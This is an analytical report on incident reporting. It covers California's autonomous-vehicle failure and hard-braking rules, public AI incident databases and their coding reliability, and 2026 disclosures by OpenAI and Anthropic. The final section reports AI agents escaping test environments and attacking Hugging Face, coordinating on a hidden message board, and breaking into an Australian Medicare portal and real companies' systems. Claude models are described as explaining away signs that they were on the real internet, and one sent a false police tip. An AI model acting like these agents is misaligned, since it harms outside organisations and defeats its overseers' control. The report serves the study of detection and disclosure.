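System failure reports are the direct successor to disengagement reports. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company must report a failure if the test driver took over in response, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover, so firm B could no longer use its replays to leave cases out.

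But a takeover used to count if the technology had failed or if safety required it, and under the new definition there has to be a malfunction. Suppose every component works as designed, but the software misjudges a cyclist's speed and the driver grabs the wheel. This was clearly a disengagement under the old rule, but now it counts only if the company regards a bad decision as a malfunction. The DMV may intend a broad reading, since the definition includes "degraded" performance and the form lists the actions of other road users as a possible cause. Companies still have to decide what counts, and they may again decide differently.

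Driverless cars have no one on board to take over, so companies must report a malfunction to the DMV only if the car gets stuck, crashes, attracts police attention or, during testing, brakes hard. If a robotaxi's perception fails for two seconds and recovers without any of these happening, the company doesn't have to report it.

### A trigger that needs no judgement

For hard braking, the DMV replaced judgement with a measurement. A company must report a braking event if the automated system

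- cut the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph)
- braked at more than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds
- did so in autonomous mode on a public road with a posted limit of 35 mph or more.

The rule applies only to cars on testing permits. Braking must meet both the speed and time conditions to count. Half a second of braking at just over 5 metres per second squared does not count, because a car takes about 0.6 seconds to lose 3 metres per second at that rate. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds loses enough speed, but the braking is too short to count.

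A trigger that counts only the software's own hard braking removes two of the faults in the old ranking. A nervous test driver cannot worsen the score, and a company cannot argue that an event was harmless. A program can also extract the events from the logs without human review. Differences between roads still affect the score, since traffic forces more hard stops in some places than in others.

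Each report also includes the distance to the object when braking began and the car's closing speed. Together these give the time-to-collision used in the extrapolation methods described earlier. The company must also state what kind of object the system perceived, and one option is "no recognized object". Even before a rear-end collision, a cluster of those reports would point to cars braking for nothing, the fault behind NHTSA's investigation of Cruise.

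Hard braking triggers a report whether the car stopped for a child or a shadow. The DMV raised the threshold during drafting because it feared that reports of sensible braking would mislead the public, and it restricted the requirement to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. That restriction makes sense for rear-end crashes, but it leaves out most residential streets, where speed limits are usually lower and pedestrians are most exposed.

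More seriously, the data omit cases where a car should have braked and didn't. If a robotaxi fails to see a pedestrian and misses them by half a metre, there is no braking event. The closest calls, which matter most for extrapolation, may therefore be missing. Swerves are missing too. A company that wanted a better record could also tune its cars to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared, which would be dangerous when harder braking was needed.

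The DMV also dropped an earlier draft's requirement that companies seeking changes to a driverless permit describe what contributed to each braking event and what they had done about it. Companies objected to the manual work, and the DMV settled for fields that software can fill in. The DMV can still ask a company about a particular case.

### The power cut of December 2025

According to the State Assembly, before the new rules the DMV learned of cars stalled in traffic only from social media and the news. San Francisco knew of some cases from emergency calls. In January 2023 the county transportation authority wrote that cars had blocked lanes for minutes to hours, and that the calls probably reflected a fraction of the cases, since most came late at night when few people were around to notice.

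On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the state's utilities commission. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

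Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at most 63, and Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved the car themselves. Some of the stops were ordinary waits in traffic, so fewer than 1,593 were failures.

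Disengagement reports would have contained none of this, because Waymo's commercial service ran under a deployment permit and was exempt from filing them. Even without the exemption, few of the stops would have counted as disengagements, because the software usually kept control while the car waited.

The new rules would have captured only slightly more. Under them, an immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven away, either on the spot or remotely. That excludes the 96%, as well as some of the retrieved cars, which had parked out of the flow of traffic. A robotaxi that activists disable by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, as some did in 2023, counts if someone has to move it, but one that holds up a fire engine for ten minutes and then drives off does not.

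The form is good for the stops that do qualify. It covers how long the car stood there, whether it blocked emergency vehicles or railway tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. The question about nearby cars would reveal a cluster at one intersection, but not a shortage of remote staff that delays cars all over a city. Because many of the 1,593 stops that evening shared that one cause, they are closer to a single large incident than to independent ones, and the number of stops per mile would be a poor forecast of the next bad evening.

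The figure of 1,593 exists because the utilities commission has its own measure, the "stoppage event", a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo at first claimed the number was confidential, then released it voluntarily while reserving the right to keep its regular stoppage data secret. The company has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out.

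### Failures outside every category, and the first data

In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California, declaring its cars' incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard (Price, 2026, *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*). The April rules had allowed the DMV to impose partial restrictions like this one, where previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The two new reports cover stops and hard braking, so they miss a car that drives into a closed lane without doing either. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated car break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. These notices cover some of what the other reports miss, but only when an officer sees the violation.

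The rules may not last in their present form. Inside Global Tech notes that the new reports overlap with federal ones. It adds that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the regulations, which also allow driverless heavy trucks, and that the Teamsters union has threatened legal action over the regulations.

Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. No figures from either seem to have become public by early December. The DMV also repealed the old rule before companies had to report on testing after November 2025, so takeovers from the following roughly nine months may never enter a public record. It also did not run the two systems side by side for a year, which would have shown how many of the old disengagements count as system failures. The first figures will therefore not show whether test cars have improved since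 2025.

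## Public databases of AI incidents

For most AI systems other than cars, no regulator publishes accounts of individual failures, so outsiders depend mainly on databases built from press reports. Sean McGregor began work on one of these, the AI Incident Database, in late 2018, starting with a spreadsheet. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he recalls that companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of AI failures like the one in aviation. In May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

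### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a document by filling in a form with its web address, title, author, dates and full text. Most submissions are news articles, and most contributors send in something they happened to read. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

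The database calls each of these documents a report. An incident is an entry that editors write about the event itself, and it can have from one report to dozens. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, give the example of a can of bear repellent punctured in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One article said an "automated machine" had punctured the can, leaving one worker in critical condition and 54 others in need of treatment. Another said in its headline that the accident had sent 24 workers to hospital, and blamed a robot. The editors' description mentions the robot and the 24 hospital cases but not the other workers.

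When a new report arrives, editors first search for an existing entry on the same event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to attach the report to that entry even if it adds a lawsuit, a recall or an apology. If the report concerns a separate event in which the same system did similar harm for similar reasons, they can record it as a variant of the earlier incident. Otherwise, they open a new incident if the source shows what happened and to whom, the harm probably would not have occurred in the same way without the AI system, and the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience. A chatbot outage does not normally count, even if many users complain. Editors record dangers that have not yet led to an event separately, as "issues".

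The database accepts near misses, but only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Errors confined to a company's testing normally don't qualify either. These rules keep the collection focused on events that caused harm or came close to it, but they exclude most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked. Other developers could use those cases to learn how often such a safeguard is needed.

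Repeated failures are harder to catalogue. A translation tool with a gender bias can make the same mistake for any number of users, and a language model that seldom invents facts can still mislead thousands of people. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) present variants as a way to index such repetitions. But crashes involving the same model of car often have separate entries, and editors may open a new incident whenever a variant would obscure a distinct place, company or consequence. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, has one incident number. Counting each family separately would be just as defensible and would give a much higher total.

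### How coders classify an entry

Researchers add codes to the entries so that others can search and compare them. A taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, records the type of harm and whether it was tangible, such as an injury, or intangible. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what the system was for, what technique it used and why it failed. Human annotators apply both taxonomies, which is slow work. By 2024 they had coded 214 incidents with the first and 188 with the second, out of more than 750. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model has since sorted all the entries by type of risk and broad cause, using taxonomies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

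Press reports usually make clear what an AI system was for, but often not how it worked or why it failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes a method in which annotators infer those facts from the text, their technical knowledge and the labels on earlier incidents. They mark each label as known or potential, which shows the uncertainty, but counts of causes can still mislead. If annotators label new incidents partly by analogy with old ones, common labels tend to become more common, so ten incidents with the same potential cause are weaker evidence than ten independent observations.

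### One entry, and what it leaves out

Atherton and McGregor's examples include an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case, and which contained legal errors generated by AI. Suppose a contributor reads about it and submits the article. Following the guide, an editor would produce roughly this entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Names the firm, the motion and the case, and states that the motion contained AI-generated legal errors |
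| Date | The day the firm filed the motion, not the day of the article |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell; law firms |
| Harmed parties | The bankruptcy court; courts; the parties to this case; parties to legal proceedings |
| Implicated system | Generative AI systems; AI-assisted legal drafting systems |
| Developer | No named company, unless a source identifies the tool |

The guide pairs specific names with general classes so that someone can find every case involving a law firm. It also warns editors not to guess the developer from a firm's client list.

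This entry would be useful to a court that wanted to know how often lawyers file such errors. An engineer trying to prevent the next one would need different facts:

- which model, in which version, wrote the text
- what the lawyer asked for and which documents the model had
- whether the logs show a search of a legal database, or an answer from memory
- how many other motions lawyers had drafted with the same tool without errors.

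The last of the four items is the exposure, and the entry includes none of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) likewise found that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. Two car crashes with different triggers can therefore receive the same code.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish between facts that editors cannot get and facts that nobody has. A company may know the model version and not publish it, but if it never logged the prompt, it could not report the prompt even if the law required it to.

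Public investigations can fill many of these gaps. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the researcher Macrae identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated vehicle. Macrae's material included detailed official reports on the crash, which most incidents in the database never get.

### Three other collections

The AIAAIC Repository (for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also relies on public sources and human editors. Its wider scope includes misleading marketing, job losses and environmental damage. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

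The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. It takes clusters of related articles from a news service, and language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies cases from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm, and collects none of its own.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
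|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | Public reports, mostly from the media | A news service | The AI Incident Database |
| Inclusion rule | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Same as its source |
| Automation | People decide what to include; people and software classify | People select and edit | Language models filter and classify | A language model classifies |
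| Size | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | 1,009 incidents, 411 issues (September 2024) | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) | Same as its source, apart from delays |

The OECD's incident total is inflated. Its software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can count an article that appears a week after the others as a second incident. It also counts some trend stories that describe no particular event.

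But duplicates explain only part of the gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. They removed OECD entries that involved no actual harm or in which AI played no part, and combined records of the same event. Of the 9,001 incidents that remained, 2,872 came from the two edited databases and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. Volunteers who submit incidents they happen to read about evidently miss many that appear in the news.

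### How reliable the entries are

Two people who read the same entry usually agree on what sort of problem it describes. Researchers measure this agreement with statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two coders averaged an alpha of 0.94 on incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their alpha was only 0.43 for recruitment, because one coder included dismissals by algorithm in that category and the other classified them as supervision of employees.

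Coders agree less about why a system failed than about what harm it caused. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on the type of failure. This may be because articles describe the harm in detail, while coders have to guess at the failure.

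Software has become good at labelling incidents. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged the same five incidents, and on average 71% of the tags they used were shared. The overlap between ChatGPT and the human coders was only about 55%. In 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with a human coder on 100 incidents and measured their agreement at a kappa of 0.92. The 2026 study used a fixed list of labels, which is easier than inventing tags, so better models may account for only part of the improvement. Even perfect agreement would show only that the coders had read an article the same way, and the article could still be wrong.

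Coverage is a bigger weakness than coding. The United States accounted for 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). American companies deploy a lot of AI, but the country probably doesn't have eight times as many failures as China. *A pragmatic classification framework* contrasts a shocking answer from an American chatbot, which can go viral within hours, with a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English. The model marks down everyone in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, but each applicant sees only a single refusal, and no journalist learns of the pattern.

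Nobody seems to have measured the share of entries whose technical cause is known, but the available figures suggest that it is small. By 2024 only about a quarter of incidents had any label from the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, even counting labels marked as potential. Developers could supply the missing facts, but Richards and colleagues, who studied 962 incidents, found an official company response for only 5.8% of new incidents since 2023, when the editors began tagging such responses. They conclude that the database has fallen short of its original aim of helping engineers learn from one another's failures, but is a good source on how companies, victims and lawmakers react to incidents. For example, many incidents in which a large technology company both built and operated the system drew little or no formal response. Deepfakes by unknown makers seem to have produced the strongest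 demand for new laws.

### Linking reports to incidents automatically

Matching reports to incidents takes editors' time, and Russo and colleagues tested whether software could do it. They used an October 2024 copy of the AI Incident Database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. A language model turned the title and text of each report into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and did the same for each incident. For each report, the software ranked all the incidents by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the incident's vector and the report's vector point in the same direction.

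They trained the models on 75% of the reports, used 12.5% to tune them and tested them on the remaining 475.

| Method | Correct incident in the top three | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25, a standard search method) | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Best vector model, title only | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Best vector model, title and text | 98.2% | 99.0% |

The best model nearly always ranked the correct incident first. Its mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a correct incident in first place, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on, was 0.963. When the researchers added training data in chronological order, top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, though it dipped to 88.3% in between.

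This would let editors check three entries instead of searching through hundreds. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new one. For example, it didn't have to decide whether an article about a Tesla crash described one already in the database or a different one, and similar wording is a poor guide to that. A mistake there would make the incident count wrong, whereas a poor ranking only takes up some of an editor's time.

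### Why a rising count does not show rising risk

Like any count of reports, a yearly count of entries in an incident database depends on how much AI is used and how many incidents go unreported, as well as on how risky the systems are. If the database is built from news stories, the count also depends on what interests journalists and how much spare time the database's editors have.

*A pragmatic classification framework* shows how far apart the count and the risk can be. Its example is conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it:

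| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| The same, without duplicates and trend stories | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.6 |

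By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose, but a given conversation about self-harm became much less likely to go wrong. The first row alone could give the mistaken impression that chatbots had become six times as dangerous. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. A simulation that allowed for this sort of error gave a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both had risen. The remaining 31% was too close to call.

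Abraham and colleagues checked the AI Incident Database against a much better record, the crash reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database recorded at most four incidents. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance. The comparison is a little unfair, since the database's series seems to include Teslas and crashes in other states, and many of California's collisions were too minor to be news. Still, the news-based series would have been almost useless for judging whether crashes were becoming more frequent.

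People draw such conclusions anyway. In early 2026 a post on the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham, McGregor and colleagues present this as a warning about how much weight the public gives to an informal post. McGregor's notes, however, list the Guardian article among the database's achievements.

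### What the databases are good for

This matters little to someone who needs examples rather than rates. A single documented case is enough to show that a type of failure can happen, and a standards committee or an auditor can check whether its list of risks covers that type. The AI Incident Database uses the Goals, Methods and Failures labels to generate checklists, so a team planning a system can look up what has gone wrong with similar ones.

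The databases also record harms that companies do not report. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risk disclosures that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. They had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. For half of these, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

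The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. Alphabet gave no such warning, before or after, about a change to Google's search algorithms that month that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. US law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which may not include losses that fall on others. The result depends somewhat on how finely one divides the risks, but even if a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, the filings would not have covered 26% of the incidents.

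### The federation that has not appeared

McGregor expected companies and governments to build their own databases alongside the AI Incident Database and share the contents, so he named the organisation that runs his the Responsible AI Collaborative. In June 2026 he wrote that after eight years this federated system had not developed as he had hoped, and that the effort was probably at an impasse. Companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes, but fear of lawsuits discourages them from explicitly recording harms as harms. He now advises governments to begin with security incidents, which companies are already used to sharing, and to broaden the collection later.

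A federation would also need its members to describe incidents in the same terms. The OECD has drawn up a common reporting framework, based partly on earlier work to which McGregor's group contributed, and he credits it with starting work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. Incompatible records created extra work for Allmendinger and colleagues when they merged incident databases. They had to identify the responsible companies again because the AI Incident Database can list hackers as deployers of the system they attacked. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, they found no date on which the harm began and had to use the date under which a database had listed the case.

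Security specialists may resist a single format. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse argued in a piece for the OECD that security specialists and the wider safety community have different priorities and methods, and that imposing one group's norms on the other slows adoption. A common form also cannot supply missing facts. An editor working from a newspaper article will usually have to leave the field for the model version empty.

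## What AI developers have disclosed about their own models' failures

Developers' own accounts of their models' failures can draw on logs that journalists never see, which often include the reasoning a model wrote as it worked. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a series of such accounts. Most concern agents that broke into an outside organisation's systems, or sent something to them, during testing or internal use.

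### Hugging Face noticed first

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, trying to steal the solutions to the test. Hugging Face traced roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and OpenAI later found that its agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

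Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack began on July 8 and peaked from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 the company found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. It said so publicly on July 21, after Hugging Face had called in the FBI.

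OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and the activity leading up to the attack dated back to May. But a law requiring OpenAI to report its incidents would not have produced a report before July 20, because OpenAI did not know it had an incident to report.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI then let outsiders examine what its agents had done. According to a METR statement, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at the company's offices for six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of individual runs. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

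The agents shared a plan, so their attack, like the stalling of Waymo cars during the power cut, is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. The differences between agents are more useful to study. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and most never joined the board. At least one agent that came across the plan identified it as malicious and refused to take part. An engineer can compare its transcript with those of agents that joined in, which would not be possible from a press report.

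METR (2026) took no payment for the investigation, but the scope was narrow. The investigators looked mostly at July 7 to 13. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. They could therefore examine why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but left OpenAI to examine why it had taken 11 days to notice the attack.

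In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the investigation, one reader called these terms of access extremely restrictive. The reader wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. The comparison seems right about what was missing, because the board decides for itself what to examine after a plane crash, including what the airline knew. Still, three outsiders had a thousand transcripts, which is much more than Cruise offered anyone in 2023.

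Anthropic has since signed a longer agreement with METR, which will review intrusions by Anthropic's models for eight weeks. The two sides can extend the agreement, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

### What the old logs contained

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to review theirs. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the earliest intrusion dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the organisations concerned had noticed any of them. In one case, the model was assigned a fictional company as its target, but it found a real company with the same name and took several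 hundred rows of data.

Anthropic's initial count of three intrusions was too low. To disclose quickly, the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and identified a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the same four intrusions and no others as severe. This is reassuring, though a Claude model may share some blind spots with the Claude models it is checking.

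OpenAI also searched its past runs after the Hugging Face attack and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

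Several of the events disclosed from July onwards had happened months earlier and came to light because the companies had started looking, so the disclosures are poor evidence that models had suddenly become worse behaved. They are much better evidence that publishing an incident can help others, since within days of one company's report, another company discovered intrusions nobody had noticed.

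### Four dates for each event

Hoefer points out that the false tip to the Philadelphia police involves several timelines. The other cases do too. Dates below are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Event | Happened | Developer noticed | Those affected learned of it | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 19–20 | By July 16, on their own | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
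| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| OpenAI's six incidents | From October 2025 | Probably March or later | No notice described | September 16 |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | From April | By July 30 | Around July 30 | July 30 |
| Fourth intrusion by a Claude model | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By October 9 | By October 9 | October 9 |
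| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | October 9 |

(The Medicare intrusion happened on June 19 in Australia. The date in the third row is an inference: the earliest of the six incidents took place in October 2025, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the six months before September.)

Most of the delay came before anyone at the developer knew of the incident. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the intrusion and the notice, and OpenAI was unaware of the problem for up to 55 of them. The fourth Claude intrusion went unnoticed for at least six months. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, about 70 of which passed before Anthropic found it.

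The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). That complaint combines two faults, slow detection and slow reporting. Once Anthropic knew about the tip, it took about one or two weeks to tell the police, whereas OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Under a deadline that starts at detection, Anthropic would have done fairly well and OpenAI would have been late. But in both cases the longer wait came before detection, and only better monitoring would have shortened it.

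OpenAI said it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). But quick reports can miss things, as Anthropic's incomplete first search shows. The US approach to reporting car crashes, which accepts that quick reports may contain errors, would suit AI too, provided that companies correct their first reports as Anthropic did.

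Even the date of notice can be ambiguous. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The government revealed the intrusion on September 24, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). A developer can therefore send notice on time without reaching anyone who can act on it. To prevent this, developers would need a known contact at each agency, and the agency would need someone on duty.

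In Philadelphia the delay did little harm. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been told to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was for submitting tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the model's tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. But nobody at Anthropic could have known that in July, and the company would have learned of the tip no sooner if an officer had spent August following it up.

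Slow detection also distorts any count of recent incidents. The false tip became public 83 days after the model sent it. With the same delay, a similar incident on November 1 would become public on January 23. A total compiled in early December will therefore undercount the autumn's incidents, though some of the missing ones will be added later. Epidemiologists correct for such delays when they count recent infections, but they can estimate the usual delay from thousands of cases. The data here has only seven rows, and it lacks the longest delays because nobody has found those incidents yet.

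### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

OpenAI adopted disclosure rules after outsiders uncovered an incident it had kept to itself. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The pages were gone, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history and published their findings on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

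OpenAI published the framework on September 16, together with the six incidents. Fried and Sabin describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and put on one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

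The company may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks a case should be disclosed can take it to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, much as any pilot can report to ASRS, but the report stays inside the company, whose reputation is at stake. Everyone who can overrule the employee or hear the appeal also works for OpenAI.

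The deadlines would also have applied to very few of the events in the table. Every event except OpenAI's six incidents involves an outside organisation, so a company using this procedure would probably have put those events on the track without a fixed deadline. Having no deadline is defensible while a vulnerability is still open, because publishing it would invite others to use it, but these are also the cases in which somebody outside the company most needs to know.

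The Medicare intrusion was an early test of the procedure. When OpenAI announced the procedure, it had known about the intrusion for at least five weeks and had emailed the Australian agency six days earlier, but it did not include the intrusion among the six cases. Government staff were still assessing the damage and worried that OpenAI might go public before they were ready, so waiting was arguably considerate. An initial notice that left out the agency's name might have told the public sooner while addressing the staff's worry. The public instead learned of the intrusion from the Australian government.

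### Selection and exposure

The wiki episode is a rare look at an incident that a developer had decided, at least for the time being, not to publish. Outsiders found it because the agents had written on a public website that kept its edit history. When a failure leaves no public trace, as when an agent hides its mistakes during training or copies files from a private server, the public depends on the developer choosing to disclose it.

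OpenAI and Anthropic have so many entries in the table largely because they searched their logs and published what they found, so a developer with no entries is not necessarily safer.

The accounts also don't report cases in the same way. OpenAI described its six cases one by one. Anthropic's October report groups cases under four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting at restricted data, and working around limits on a web tool. The report describes examples, so readers can't work out the total number of cases. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions. That is probably true of a police tip that went to spam, but each company rates severity on its own scale.

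Anthropic's search for intrusions is a partial exception, since the company also reported how many transcripts it searched. It first found three intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After the wider search it had four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the models had done nothing different. The larger collection includes many runs in which a model could not have reached the internet. The best denominator for estimating risk would be the number of test runs with a live connection. Even then the estimate would be imprecise, because with four events the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten.

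The disclosures explain the causes of failures far better than the public databases do. Anthropic identified two recurring faults in its models' four intrusions. The models tended to ignore or explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Other developers can look for the same faults in their own logs. A journalist could have reported that a model attacked a company, but only the transcript shows that the model had seen signs that the company was real. Models' written reasoning does not always reflect why they acted, so this evidence needs some care.

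### Whether basic security would have been enough

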